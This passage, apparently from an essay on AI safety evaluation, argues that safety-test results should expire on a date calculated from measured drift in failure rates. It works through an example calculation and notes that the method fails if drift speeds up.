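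One objection is that the expiry date is arbitrary, since the model will be no more dangerous on October 1 than on September 30. Companies also have practical reasons for choosing one interval over another. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a sensible reason but is unrelated to how quickly the results go out of date.

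The company can answer the objection by calculating the date from measured drift:

months until expiry = (highest acceptable failure rate − upper bound at the time of the test) / largest expected monthly rise

Suppose the company kept last year's model and ran it on 100,000 real conversations from each month since its release. In the worst month, failures rose from zero to 20. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 20 is about 12 to 31, so a cautious estimate of the monthly rise is 31 per 100,000, or 3.1 per 10,000. The acceptable failure rate is 10 per 10,000, and the June test gives an upper bound of 0.1 per 10,000. At the cautious estimate, the rate would reach the acceptable limit in (10 − 0.1) / 3.1, or about 3.2 months. The company rounds this down and treats the June result as valid until the end of September.

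Anyone who disagrees with the expiry date can now dispute a particular number. If the monthly rise could be twice as large, for example, the result should expire after about seven weeks. Someone also has to renew a dated result to keep it valid, whereas an undated result stays in use until someone objects.

The calculation still assumes that future drift will be no faster than past drift. If drift speeds up, the expiry date could come much too late. The malware detector DREBIN, for example, performed steadily for nine months and then declined sharply. The company's weekly sample would probably catch a similar decline in ordinary conversations.
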